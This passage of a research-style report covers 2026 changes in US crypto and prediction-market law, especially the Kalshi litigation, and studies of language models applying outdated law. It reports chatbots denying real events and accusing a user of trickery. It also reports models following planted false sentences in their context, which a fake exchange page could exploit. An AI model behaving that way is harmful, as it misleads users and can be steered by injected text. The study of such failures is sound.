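The March 2026 interpretation is the least secure. The SEC said in the document that it might "refine, revise, or expand upon" its views, and that Howey remains binding. A court may read Howey differently, and a new president can appoint commissioners who do. The interpretation replaced a framework that SEC staff published in 2019.

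A formal rule is harder to remove, because the agency has to repeat the rulemaking process and defend its reasons in court. The *Grayscale* ruling shows that having to defend its reasons can constrain an agency. A statute is harder still to remove, because both chambers of Congress and usually the president must agree to repeal it. The 60-vote requirement that stopped the CLARITY Act would also have made the act harder to repeal if it had passed.

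The industry wanted a law that the next SEC could not withdraw. EconoTimes' *SEC Sets Oct. 20 Deadline for Comments on Crypto Offering Plan* (2026) reports that the SEC's current chair, Paul Atkins, said Congress must provide a durable framework. Opponents thought the bill was too lenient, so its durability gave them another reason to vote against it.

The claim that approved payment stablecoins are not securities comes from a statute, while the claim that SOL is not a security is one administration's reading of a 1946 test. A language model may well learn both as the same kind of fact. If it gives the source and date of each claim, users can better judge which is more likely to have changed.

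### The European Union and China

The European Union wrote a single new law for crypto, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), instead of extending an existing legal category. MiCA applied to stablecoins from 30 June 2024 and to most other tokens and crypto companies from 30 December 2024. It covers tokens that existing financial law does not already treat as securities or similar instruments. Issuers generally have to publish a disclosure document before offering a token to the public, and exchanges need a national regulator's authorization, which is valid across the Union. Member states could allow firms already in business to continue until 1 July 2026 while they applied. A platform that was lawfully serving French customers in June 2026 could therefore have been operating unlawfully a month later without changing anything it did.

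China took the opposite course. In September 2021 its central bank and nine other state bodies declared crypto trading services and related businesses illegal financial activities. The declaration also covered foreign exchanges that serve mainland residents online, but it did not make owning bitcoin a crime in itself. Hong Kong has its own financial regulators and licenses crypto exchanges, so a model that tells a user there that "China bans crypto" would be describing the mainland's rules rather than Hong Kong's.

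## Are prediction markets legal in the United States?

The answer depends on the type of contract and the state, and it can change within weeks. On 1 December 2026 a New York judge ordered Kalshi to stop offering new sports contracts to users under 21 in the state. The order did not cover older users or other kinds of contract. Kalshi had blocked all users in Utah the week before. Its rival Polymarket was still open to Utahns on 27 November, according to KPCW's *Utah moves to drop criminal charges after Kalshi blocks Utah users* (2026), but by 5 December it had confirmed that it would leave too, according to FOX 13 News' *Judge rules against Trump administration on Utah's Kalshi crackdown*.

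Like the SEC with crypto, the CFTC has changed its position on prediction markets. It now holds that federal law alone governs event contracts on the exchanges it oversees. Dozens of states and most of the appeals courts that have ruled disagree, and the states want to apply their gambling laws to contracts on sports.

### What the Commodity Exchange Act provides

The dispute is about a few passages of the Commodity Exchange Act, the federal law on derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat. The act's definition of a swap includes a contract whose payout depends on whether an event happens, if the event is "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". The law firm Paul Weiss quotes this test in its memorandum on the first appeals ruling.

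A contract that pays a ski resort when too little snow falls would easily fit the statutory language. Gary Gensler, who chaired the CFTC and later the SEC, traces that language to a 2000 law and to the growth of such weather derivatives, according to Mondaq's *Dodd and Gensler Urge Supreme Court Review of Sports Event Contracts*. Congress carried it into the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its response to the financial crisis. Judges disagree about whether a contract on the result of a football game also fits.

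The act also gives the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction" over swaps traded on a registered exchange. Read alone, those words seem to leave the states no role. But the act contains savings clauses, which preserve other laws. One preserves federal and state law for transactions outside a registered exchange.

Dodd-Frank lets the CFTC prohibit an event contract that it finds contrary to the public interest if the contract involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, activity that is illegal under federal or state law, or similar activity that the CFTC names by regulation. The CFTC's regulation 40.11 is stricter as written, because it bars exchanges from listing any contract that involves gaming. Yet by April 2026 the CFTC had never reviewed or prohibited a sports contract.

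Both sides can cite the special rule. Kalshi can argue that Congress had no reason to let the CFTC ban gaming contracts unless the CFTC already had authority over them. The states can argue that Congress wanted to keep gambling off these exchanges, and that it would be odd to read the same law as protecting gambling from the states.

### How the CFTC changed sides

The CFTC initially opposed both companies. In early 2022 Polymarket, which runs on crypto, settled a CFTC case over operating an unregistered market and stopped serving Americans. It returned by buying a registered exchange, QCX, in July 2025. That September the CFTC issued a no-action letter, a promise not to pursue certain breaches of reporting and record-keeping rules, according to CCN's *Third Circuit Hearing Could Reshape Sports Prediction Trading as Polymarket Eyes Reentry*. By March 2026 QCX was suing Michigan to stop the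 state from applying its gambling laws. The answer from a model whose training text ended in 2024 would be that Polymarket is closed to Americans. That is no longer true for the country as a whole, though it has been true again for people in Utah since Polymarket decided to leave the state.

Kalshi registered as an exchange in 2020. In 2023 the CFTC refused to let it list contracts on which party would control each house of Congress, calling them unlawful gaming and contrary to the public interest. Kalshi sued, and on 6 September 2024 Judge Jia Cobb ruled in its favour, as CoinDesk's *CFTC Pleads With Judge to Block Kalshi Election Contracts for 14 Days* (2024) reported. In her opinion, published later that month, Cobb reasoned that an election is neither a game nor an illegal activity. The CFTC appealed, then dropped the appeal in May 2025 under the new administration. Cobb's reasoning helps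 Kalshi less with sports contracts, because a football match is a game.

Kalshi started listing sports contracts in January 2025. That September the CFTC confirmed that it had taken no official action to approve any exchange's sports contracts, according to Mondaq's *Disagreement Deepens Among Federal Courts*. By February 2026 the CFTC was defending such contracts in court, and on 2 April it sued Arizona, Connecticut and Illinois to stop them from enforcing their gambling laws against registered exchanges. The CFTC has sued 12 states, according to UA.News' *US court allows Maryland to apply gambling law to Kalshi*, which relays a CNBC report from November.

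The CFTC has set out this position mostly in lawsuits and orders, which a later commission could withdraw. The position also has a political context, since Donald Trump Jr. advised Kalshi from early 2025 until November 2026 and his investment firm has a stake in Polymarket, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ's 'absurd' gamble to rescue billion-dollar firm craps out* (2026).

State regulators objected to the sports contracts within months. In March 2025 New Jersey ordered Kalshi to stop and to void existing bets, and Kalshi sued. Federal trial judges in New Jersey and Nevada sided with the company that April, while a judge in Maryland sided with the state in August. On 24 November 2025, the Nevada judge, Andrew Gordon, lifted his order protecting Kalshi and rejected the reasoning behind it. The training data of a model with a mid-2025 cutoff could include Gordon's April ruling but not his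 November one.

A lot of money depends on the outcome. Sports typically make up 80 percent or more of weekly trading on prediction markets, according to WYSO's *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future* (2026). State-licensed sportsbooks pay billions of dollars in state taxes and regard the new exchanges as rivals that cut corners. However, DraftKings and FanDuel have also entered the prediction business.

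### Four appeals rulings

Four federal appeals courts had ruled by early December 2026, three of them for the states.

| Court and date (2026) | States in the circuit | Result | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Circuit, 6 April | Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania | For Kalshi, 2–1 | The contracts are swaps, and federal law displaces state gambling law on registered exchanges. |
| Ninth Circuit, 28 August | Alaska, Arizona, California, Hawaii, Idaho, Montana, Nevada, Oregon, Washington | For Nevada, unanimous | Federal law displaces state law for swaps on a registered exchange, but these contracts are not swaps. |
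| Sixth Circuit, 25 September | Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio, Tennessee | For Ohio and Tennessee | State law would still apply even if the contracts were swaps (an alternative ground). |
| Fourth Circuit, 17 November | Maryland, North Carolina, South Carolina, Virginia, West Virginia | For Maryland, 2–1 | The majority shared no ground. One judge found no clear displacement of state law; the other found that the contracts are not swaps. |

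The other 29 states are in circuits whose appeals courts have not decided the question. An appeals ruling binds the federal trial courts in its circuit, but state courts do not have to follow it, even on a point of federal law. The rulings may also turn out to be temporary. The Third Circuit, for instance, decided only that Kalshi was likely to win, which was enough to protect the company while its case continued.

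The Sixth Circuit's ruling resolved a disagreement between two federal judges in its region. The judge in Tennessee had sided with Kalshi in February, and the judge in Ohio had sided with the state in March. The appeals court sided with both states, and on 1 December the full court declined to rehear the case, as Perera reports.

### Whether a sports contract is a swap

The Third Circuit read the definition of a swap literally. New Jersey argued that the event underlying a swap must itself be connected to a financial instrument or measure. The majority replied that the event need only be associated with a possible economic consequence, and that a game's result has such consequences for sponsors, advertisers, television networks, teams and local communities. New Jersey objected that this reading would bring bingo and ping-pong under the CFTC's jurisdiction. The majority called such cases far-fetched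 and noted that Congress had let the CFTC and the SEC define "swap" further.

Robert Shelby, a federal trial judge in Utah, strengthened the objection on 4 December. The act generally requires ordinary customers to trade swaps on a registered exchange. If any bet on a football game is a swap, two friends who bet on a game are breaking federal law, and so is a sportsbook that takes bets under a state licence. Shelby warned that the CFTC's reading would allow millions of bets, however small, to be prosecuted as federal felonies, and he refused to read the act that broadly.

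The Third Circuit's answer to the bingo objection does not fully address this point, because the two friends would be breaking the law until the agencies wrote an exception. The majority limited its conclusion to contracts traded on a registered exchange. But the part of the definition it relied on does not mention exchanges, so it is hard to see why the same bet would be a swap on Kalshi but not between the two friends.

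Gensler and former senator Christopher Dodd, a principal sponsor of Dodd-Frank, have both filed briefs arguing that sports contracts are not swaps. They contend that the contract's own payout cannot count as the economic consequence a swap requires, because then every bet would be a swap. They consider the effects on advertisers and broadcasters too indirect, because Congress wanted derivatives markets to help businesses hedge risks and discover prices. Dodd adds that parlays, which combine bets on several results, fit that purpose especially poorly when the games are unrelated.

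Whether a contract meets the definition depends on the event, not the buyer's motive. A speculator who buys a wheat contract has no crop to protect, but the contract is still a derivative, and Gensler himself accepts that hedging markets need speculators to take the other side. The common version of this argument, that nobody hedges anything by betting on football, is therefore weaker than it sounds. The states need to show that the result of a game lacks the kind of economic consequence the definition requires.

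The Ninth Circuit agreed with the states on this question, as did Judge Stephanie Thacker of the Fourth Circuit, who wrote, "What is happening here is sports betting." One of the other two judges on her panel thought the contracts were swaps, and the other, Roger Gregory, did not decide.

### Whether federal law displaces state gambling law

Even if the contracts are swaps, a court has to decide whether federal law displaces a state's gambling law. Courts sometimes infer that Congress meant to regulate a whole field alone, and the outcome then depends largely on how they define the field. The Third Circuit defined it as trading on registered exchanges, where the act gives the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction, rather than as gambling, a broader field that states have traditionally regulated. The majority also found that New Jersey's ban would obstruct the act's purpose by bringing back the patchwork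 of state rules that Congress replaced when it created the CFTC. Kalshi likewise argues that 50 regulators cannot each govern one national exchange.

Judge Jane Roth dissented without deciding whether the contracts were swaps. She saw them as gambling, an area the states have long governed and where courts presume that Congress has not displaced state law. She thought the CFTC's control of exchange trading was too narrow to overcome that presumption, and that the savings clauses showed Congress expected some state regulation to continue. She also argued that Kalshi could obey both federal and state law, and that New Jersey's law might help Congress achieve its aims, because she read the special rule and regulation 40.11 as attempts to keep gambling off the exchanges.

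Gregory reasoned similarly in the Fourth Circuit. He assumed that the contracts were swaps, asked whether Congress had clearly displaced Maryland's authority over sports gambling, and found that it had not. The Sixth Circuit's alternative ground supports the same conclusion. The Ninth Circuit, however, accepted, like the Third Circuit, that federal law displaces state law for true swaps on a registered exchange, although it ruled for the other side.

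Two of the three Fourth Circuit judges agreed that Maryland may enforce its law. After the decision, a Kalshi spokesperson told CBS News that judges could not agree on why the company was wrong, which is accurate but does not help Kalshi in Maryland.

The difference in reasoning matters more for contracts on other subjects. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, a contract on the Federal Reserve's next interest-rate decision, which has obvious financial consequences, would probably be a swap and therefore beyond the reach of state gambling law. Gregory's reasoning protects it less reliably because he would let some state gambling law apply even to swaps, although he limited his conclusion to the facts about sports before him. A model would be reading too much into these decisions if it concluded that the states would win on every event contract.

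### Utah's criminal charges

Utah bans all gambling, so Kalshi cannot solve its legal problem there by getting a licence. *Utah may crack down on Kalshi after emergency injunction rejected* (Winslow, 2026) reports that Shelby first ruled against the company in August 2026 and that the Tenth Circuit refused in September to protect it during its appeal. The CFTC sued Utah on 27 October. The Salt Lake Tribune's *After Kalshi pulls out of Utah, state moves to drop criminal charges* (2026) reports that Attorney General Derek Brown filed 14 charges, 13 of them felonies, against Kalshi and its founders, Tarek Mansour and Luana Lopes Lara, the next day.

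Kalshi suspended its Utah operations on 23 November. Brown moved to drop the charges the next day but kept the right to refile them if the company returned, according to The Block's *Utah moves to drop criminal charges against Kalshi after platform halts operations* (2026). The state's civil suit, which seeks up to about $61 million, and Kalshi's appeal in the Tenth Circuit both continue. The federal side lost again in December, when Shelby refused the CFTC's request for a temporary order stopping Utah from enforcing its law.

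Brown charged the company and its founders but not its customers. The more immediate change for someone in Utah was that the apps stopped working. FanDuel, DraftKings, Fanatics, Robinhood, Novig and ProphetX had also withdrawn by 27 November, and Polymarket announced its exit soon afterwards. Utah's gambling law did not change during this time, so a person who checked only the statute would not have learned about the withdrawals.

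### New York and the order to stay open

New York's case against Kalshi could affect customers outside the state because the company is based there. Attorney General Letitia James sued on 31 July, alleging that Kalshi runs an unlicensed gambling business. She asked for an order covering business "within or from New York". Kalshi replied that such an order would close its exchange to customers everywhere, but James denied that this was her aim, according to The Block's *Kalshi faces Monday hearing on New York order* (2026).

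Justice Melissa Crane, the state judge in the case, refused on 23 November to impose immediate restrictions but asked both sides to discuss protection for younger users. New York lets people bet with licensed sportsbooks from age 21, while Kalshi has generally accepted customers from 18. The court was concerned that the younger group bore a disproportionate share of losses.

Crane's order of 1 December covers only new sports trades by New York users under 21, and existing positions stay open. Setty (2026), in *Judge Bars Kalshi Sports Trades For New Yorkers Under 21*, describes the order as an agreement between the parties. Coin Insider's *Kalshi Ordered to Restrict Under-21 Sports Trading in NY* reports that the parties did not fully agree and that Crane adopted Kalshi's proposal. She has not decided whether the contracts are illegal gambling. She will hear arguments on 8 January 2027 about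 wider restrictions while the case continues. A New York state senator has proposed a 10 percent tax on the exchanges' trading fees, although another state official calls the business illegal.

The CFTC has tried to keep Kalshi open in New York and elsewhere. On 11 August it issued an emergency order directing the company to continue operating, and it has told exchanges to serve the whole country without state-by-state limits. Yet Kalshi had already stopped in several states to comply with court orders. The CFTC did not respond when asked whether it wanted companies to defy the courts, according to The Paypers' *Kalshi faces New York restraining order bid after remand*.

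The emergency order may also help Kalshi in court. Federal law displaces state law when a company cannot obey both, and Gregory found that Kalshi had not shown this in Maryland. If the CFTC orders Kalshi to serve a state and the state orders it to stop, Kalshi can argue that it can no longer obey both. Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in Manhattan, wrote on 10 November that the order "smacks of a collusive effort" by the regulator and the company to create such a conflict.

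### Two authorities and one contract

The question of whether a sports event contract is legal in a given place on a given date can have two official answers, while the same question about sports betting or crypto usually has one. In November 2026, the CFTC maintained that Kalshi was free to offer such a contract in Utah, Utah maintained that offering it was a crime, and neither position had replaced the other.

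The answer can also depend on the state. Two associations of gaming regulators told the Supreme Court that state law cannot be applied to a Kalshi contract in New Jersey but can be applied to the same contract elsewhere (Tupikova, 2026, *Gaming Regulator Groups Urge the Supreme Court to Hear New Jersey's Kalshi*). The Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, ruled for Kalshi, while the Fourth Circuit, which covers neighboring Maryland, ruled against it.

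A model with current information could therefore still give a misleading answer here. "Kalshi is federally regulated and legal in all 50 states" and "Kalshi is illegal gambling" were both common claims in 2026, and each presents one side's argument as settled law. An accurate answer has to include who holds the view and which court, if any, has accepted it for the user's state.

### What could settle the question

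On 2 September, New Jersey asked the Supreme Court to review its loss. According to Finance Magnates' *Federal Courts Now Disagree on Kalshi’s Sports Contracts*, the state had waited for other appeals courts to rule because the justices are more likely to take a case when those courts disagree, which they did once the Ninth Circuit ruled on 28 August. Tupikova's *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court* (2026) reports that Ohio, 38 other states, the District of Columbia, the National Football League and the Cabazon Band, a Californian tribe, backed the petition. By 9 November, three petitions from two of the appeals cases were pending, according to Vladeck, who expects the Court to step in eventually. As of 5 December, there was no report that it had agreed to do so.

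If the Supreme Court rules that sports contracts are not swaps, states could enforce their gambling laws against them. If it rules that they are swaps but that state law still applies, both the CFTC and the states would regulate the exchanges. Kalshi could operate in Utah against the state's wishes only if the Court ruled that the contracts are swaps and that state law does not apply. If the Court hears none of the cases, the appeals rulings will stand and the law will continue to differ by region.

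The CFTC could settle part of the dispute by regulation. It can propose changes to regulation 40.11, which it wrote, and work with the SEC on the definition of a swap. But a new definition would not necessarily satisfy Gregory, who would also want Congress or the CFTC to be clear about displacing state law. In mid-November, the CFTC also suspended certification of markets on what words President Trump would use, as part of closer scrutiny of contracts it considers easy to manipulate.

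Congress could answer both questions in a statute. The Senate has approved a bill that would ban contracts nationwide on terrorism, assassination, war and events likely to depend on a person's death. Those provisions would not resolve the dispute over sports contracts.

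## Do language models apply law that has been replaced, and does web search correct it?

Language models often apply replaced law when they answer from memory. Web search corrects some of these errors, but how much it helps varies greatly between models. The most direct evidence comes from Prior and colleagues, who tested models on German statutes for two kinds of error. One is post-cutoff staleness, which means applying law that was replaced after the model's training cutoff. The other is recency bias, a tendency to apply the newest rule even when an older one governs the facts.

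### Questions whose answers depend on the date

The researchers took successive versions of provisions from six German statutes, on subjects from tenancy to income tax, and had a language model write short legal cases around the amendments. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer checked the 697 cases and kept 312. They rejected cases that contained legal errors or had the same result under the old and new versions.

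In one case, a tenant receives notice from his landlord on 10 February 2025. Ten days later he objects by email on grounds of hardship, and the landlord replies that an objection needs a handwritten signature. The objection is valid, because since 1 January 2025 the Civil Code has required only "text form", which an email satisfies. Before that date, it required a handwritten signature. A model that learned only the older rule would wrongly tell the tenant that his objection had failed.

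The set contains 115 questions of this type, all on amendments after 1 November 2024. In another 113 questions, the older law applies. In one, a police officer ordered a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful, but an amendment that August allowed the police to order such samples themselves, so a model that applies current law gets the case wrong. The remaining 84 questions also depend on older law and require applying several provisions together.

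Prior and colleagues tested models on the questions without tools, with web search, and with each of two retrieval systems. In both retrieval systems, software finds the date in the question and discards every version of a provision that was not in force on that day. The model then receives the full text of the most relevant remaining provisions. In one system, the model chooses these from the statute's table of contents, while the other system chooses them by similarity to the question.

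All five models date from 2025. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 1 on its outcome, its reasoning, the provisions it cited and the version of the law it applied. The table shows the percentage of answers that got full marks for the outcome.

| Questions | Model | No tools | Web search | Date filter, table of contents | Date filter, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent amendment | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40 | 47 | 83 | 83 |
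| Recent amendment | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24 | 63 | 83 | 87 |
| Older version governs | ChatGPT-5.2 | 50 | 47 | 73 | 73 |
| Older version governs | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35 | 64 | 81 | 79 |
| Older version governs | DeepSeek V3.2 | 37 | 40 | 44 | 50 |
| Older law, several provisions | ChatGPT-5.2 | 43 | 39 | 62 | 57 |
| Older law, several provisions | Claude Opus 4.5 | 26 | 64 | 79 | 74 |
| Older law, several provisions | DeepSeek V3.2 | 27 | 30 | 45 | 39 |

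Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so ChatGPT-5.1's 40 percent without tools is worse than a coin toss would do on those. It got full marks for applying the right version of the law in only 14 percent of answers and never got full marks for its reasoning, which suggests that many of its correct outcomes were lucky. It never declined to answer, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 times, which lowered Claude's score but would have spared a user some wrong advice. These refusals are hard to interpret, though, because the prompt told the models to rely only on the legal texts provided, and in this setting there were none.

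### What web search added

On the recent amendments, web search raised Claude Sonnet 3.7's score by 39 points and ChatGPT-5.1's by only 7. The gap was wider for applying the right version of the law, where the share of answers with full marks rose from 5 to 56 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and from 14 to 17 percent for ChatGPT-5.1. With both models, a search runs only when the model calls for one. Prior and colleagues do not report how often that happened, and ChatGPT-5.1 may have searched too rarely or made poor use of what it found.

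Results were just as uneven when older law governed. With search, Claude Opus 4.5 gained 28 points on the single-provision questions and 38 on the others, while ChatGPT-5.2 did slightly worse. DeepSeek V3.2 has no search tool of its own, so the researchers' software fetched Google snippets for it, and it gained only two or three points. So a user who knows that a chatbot can search the web still knows little about whether it will apply the right law.

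Date filtering beat web search for every model and type of question. When the researchers removed the filter for a subset of questions, accuracy dropped substantially, so the advantage did not come only from having a clean collection of statutes. Even with the right text, the models got full marks for reasoning in only about half of their answers on recent amendments.

A model that grades answers about changed law may have learned the old rule. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines this kind of conflict between what a grader has learned and the reference answer. To check their grader, Prior and colleagues had a legal expert independently score 192 answers. The expert and the grader agreed closely overall, and most closely on the recent amendments, where the grader should be most likely to have learned the old rule. They agreed less on answers written with web search or no tools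 than on answers from the filtered systems.

### Recency bias in search results

To look for recency bias, Prior and colleagues divided the questions about older law at 30 October 2014, the midpoint of the period the questions covered. Models with web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, on questions whose facts fell after that date. In the other settings, the difference was small and not statistically significant. The researchers attribute the bias mainly to search and describe the overall evidence as mixed. Old versions of a statute may also be harder to find online, which would produce the same pattern even if neither the search engine nor the model was biased toward newer pages.

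Many search systems use a reranker, a model that reorders the results by relevance. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from 2023 and 2024 as rerankers. For each of 129 queries, a model ranked 100 passages. The researchers then added invented publication dates, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the bottom one, and had the model rank them again. The average date in the top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years more recent, depending on the model and the set of queries.

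A complete reversal of the list would have moved the top ten forward by 90 years, so even the largest shift was modest. The top ten also started with the oldest dates, so any reshuffling would have made it newer. Fang and colleagues don't describe ranking the list a second time without dates for comparison. However, the next ten places, which could have become older or newer, also became newer for nearly every model. In a separate test of four open models, the researchers took pairs of equally relevant passages and dated the one the model preferred 1980 and the other 2025. The models switched their preference in 9 to 25 percent of pairs on average.

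Preferring newer pages usually helps with questions about current betting law, but website owners can give an old page a new date after a trivial edit. A 2023 article saying that Polymarket is closed to Americans could therefore rank above an accurate report from 2025.

### Overturned precedents and medical verdicts

Courts can also replace law by overruling their earlier decisions. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested whether models can recognize an overruling in a text they are given. They used 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision explicitly overruled the earlier one. They gave five models available in mid-2025 the full text of the later decision, typically about 17,600 words long.

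When asked which case or cases the decision had overruled, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73 percent of the time, GPT-5 was right 71 percent of the time, and the other three models scored between 1 and 33 percent. When the question named the earlier case and asked whether the decision had overruled it, GPT-5 scored 75 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42 percent, mainly because it answered "unknown" 131 times. Both models always rejected the impossible claim that the earlier case had overruled the later one. A model that finds the right ruling through a search may therefore still be wrong about what the ruling did.

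This dataset is weak evidence of recency bias, which Prior and colleagues say it tests. GPT-5 identified 82 percent of the overrulings since 1954 and only 35 percent of those before 1882, but the early group has just 17 pairs. The models were also given the text, so the study measures how well they read a ruling more than which ruling they remember, and they may have struggled with nineteenth-century legal prose.

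Evidence on how models answer from memory comes from medicine. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected 512 questions on which an updated Cochrane review, a systematic summary of medical research, reached a different verdict from the previous version. In 2011, for example, reviewers found too little evidence that long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but by 2019 they found some. Eight models released between 2023 and January 2025 had to answer "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information" from memory. They gave the outdated verdict in 32 to 41 percent of cases.

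These figures are less alarming than they look, because a model choosing at random among three answers would give the outdated one a third of the time. The researchers also found that older reviews appear more often than newer ones in the training text of OLMo 2, an open model, and suggest that this strengthens outdated knowledge. But OLMo 2 gave the fewest outdated answers of the eight models. Individual answers are better evidence of outdated knowledge. For instance, Mistral 24B supported its answer about probiotics for premature babies by citing a 2014 review, although a 2023 update had reached a different conclusion.

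Vladika and colleagues also gave five of the models the abstract of the top result from PubMed, a medical database. This raised their F1 scores, which reflect both errors and missed answers, by 3 to 16 points, but only to between 35 and 42 out of 100.

Models also do badly when explicitly asked for older knowledge. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) compared accuracy on questions about current medical guidelines with accuracy on questions that named an earlier year. Accuracy on the older guidelines was 25 to 54 percent of accuracy on the current ones. A model that gives an outdated answer to a current question can therefore still fail to recall an older guideline when asked for it.

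How often models retain outdated content also varies with the type of change. According to *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026), they did so in 3.0 percent of cases where a revision only added something to a medical recommendation, 10.7 percent where it changed the recommendation's strength or certainty, and 9.2 percent where it narrowed the recommendation to fewer people. New York's order on Kalshi resembles the last type, because it stopped new sports trades only for users under 21.

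### When a retrieved page contradicts the model's memory

When a search does find the current rule, the model's answer can follow either the page or what the model learned in training. Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher, tested this kind of conflict in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) by placing a false sentence before each of 450 factual questions, such as who directed a given film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each did so 98 percent of the time.

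The models followed the false sentence less often when they had already given their own answer, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 still followed it in 85 percent of those cases and GPT-5.5 in 84 percent. They also followed it less often for well-known facts than for obscure ones. Llama 4 Maverick followed it in 85 percent of cases about the most obscure subjects and 54 percent about the best known.

These figures suggest that the timing of a search matters. If a chatbot looks up Maryland's position before answering, it will probably follow the article it finds. If it has already told the user that Kalshi is legal there, and the user then pastes in a report of the Fourth Circuit's ruling, it is somewhat more likely to defend its first answer. However, the test used false sentences about film directors, so the results may not apply to court rulings. The models' readiness to follow false sentences is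 also a weakness, since a fake exchange's page claiming CFTC registration could persuade a model as easily as a genuine ruling.

Sun, Bai and Dredze found in *Task Matters* (2025) that telling a model which source to trust only partly solves the problem. They tested six models, including GPT-5.2 in the paper's current version. When GPT-5.2 had to answer only from a passage, its accuracy was about 31 percentage points lower if the passage implausibly contradicted its memory than if the two agreed. When it had to ignore the passage and answer from memory, its accuracy fell from 89 percent to 34 percent if the passage contradicted its memory plausibly, and to 72 percent if it did so implausibly.

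Search results often include both old and new pages. Citing earlier studies, Jeripity Venkata reports that models shown conflicting passages favour the one that matches what they learned in training. For a model trained before a change in the law, that would usually be the older page. Fang and colleagues found that models favour pages with newer dates. Neither study tested the two tendencies against each other, so it is unclear which would be stronger when a search returns both an April article reporting that Kalshi won and a November article reporting that it lost.

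### Models that denied real events

Sometimes a model's replies deny that a change has happened. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, tested Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025. The model had no internet connection, and its training text ended in 2024. According to dig.watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, its replies denied that the year was 2025 and accused Karpathy of trickery, but accepted the date once the model had internet access.

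Models sometimes discount up-to-date documents that users give them. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a writer describes asking Gemini 3 Pro to edit a nonfiction newsletter. Google's summary of the model's reasoning showed that it treated the newsletter as a fictional scenario set in 2025. This is one user's experience, but a model could discount a report of a new law in the same way.

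On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Wired asked the free versions of several chatbots about the news that morning, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service, both denied that the capture had happened, and Perplexity suggested that such claims came from misinformation. Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

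Wired blamed the models' training cutoffs. The Tow Center, a journalism research group, disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question two days later, the chatbot searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the chatbot probably got the earlier answer wrong because it did not search. Chatbots do not search for every question because searching costs money and takes time. Companies do not disclose how their chatbots decide when to search.

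Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which led it to devote less computing power to the answer. A question containing the word "scam" might trigger a similar flag, though Perplexity has not explained what triggers it. A chatbot could also easily answer a question such as "Is Kalshi legal in Utah?" from memory, without searching the web, because the question doesn't mention recent news.

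Companies can also correct individual facts by hand. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), the standing instructions for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump had become president in January 2025, after the model's cutoff. This works for a few prominent facts, but a list of every state's rules on betting and prediction markets would be much longer and need constant updating.

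### What carries over to betting and crypto law

None of these studies covered betting, crypto or prediction markets. The German results probably apply best to changes with a clear effective date, such as the opening of Missouri's sports betting market or the start of India's ban on online money games. A model without access to current sources is likely to miss such changes for the same reason it missed the new rule on tenants' emails. For American states, a retrieval system would have to filter by place as well as date.

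Older rules can also govern disputes about these products. A French customer might ask in December 2026 whether a crypto exchange was operating lawfully when it took her order that June. The transition period that ended on 1 July may have covered the exchange. A model that applied the December rules could give the wrong answer, that the exchange already needed authorization under the EU's crypto regulation.

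The dispute over Kalshi fits the German model less well. When the German legislature amends a provision, the new version replaces the old one throughout the country on a fixed date. But the Third Circuit's ruling for Kalshi and the Fourth Circuit's ruling against it both remain in force, each in its own region. A filter that kept only law in force on 5 December would return both, and a model with a recency bias might then wrongly apply the Fourth Circuit's ruling to New Jersey, which is in the Third Circuit. Zhang and colleagues' results do not cover this situation either, because they included only explicit overrulings, and neither appeals court can overrule the other.

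Each of Prior and colleagues' questions also has one correct answer, whereas the CFTC and Utah disagreed about whether Kalshi could operate in the state. Sun and colleagues included tasks that required a model to set out two conflicting answers, but not on legal questions. Prior and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to common-law countries such as the United States, where court decisions shape the law alongside statutes.

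A database of statutes, even a carefully dated one, would also miss changes that happened without new legislation, such as the SEC's reclassification of Solana's SOL and Kalshi's withdrawal from Utah.

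## What do models say about crypto, betting and prediction markets, and does it change between versions?

A model that knows the current law may still warn people against a lawful product. For example, a chatbot could correctly report that Missouri licenses sportsbooks and then advise a user there not to open an account. A model's stance on a product appears in its warnings, refusals, rankings and recommendations. The most detailed measurements of stance are about bitcoin, and the results depend heavily on how the researcher asks. The evidence on gambling is thinner and comes mainly from journalists.

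### Bitcoin under eight frames

*Auditing Asset-Specific Preferences in Financial Large Language Models* (Wu, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.3. In May and June 2026, Wu, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, asked them to rank eight places to keep money: dollar cash, a bank deposit, a US Treasury bill, gold, bitcoin, ether, a fund tracking the S&P 500 share index, and residential real estate.

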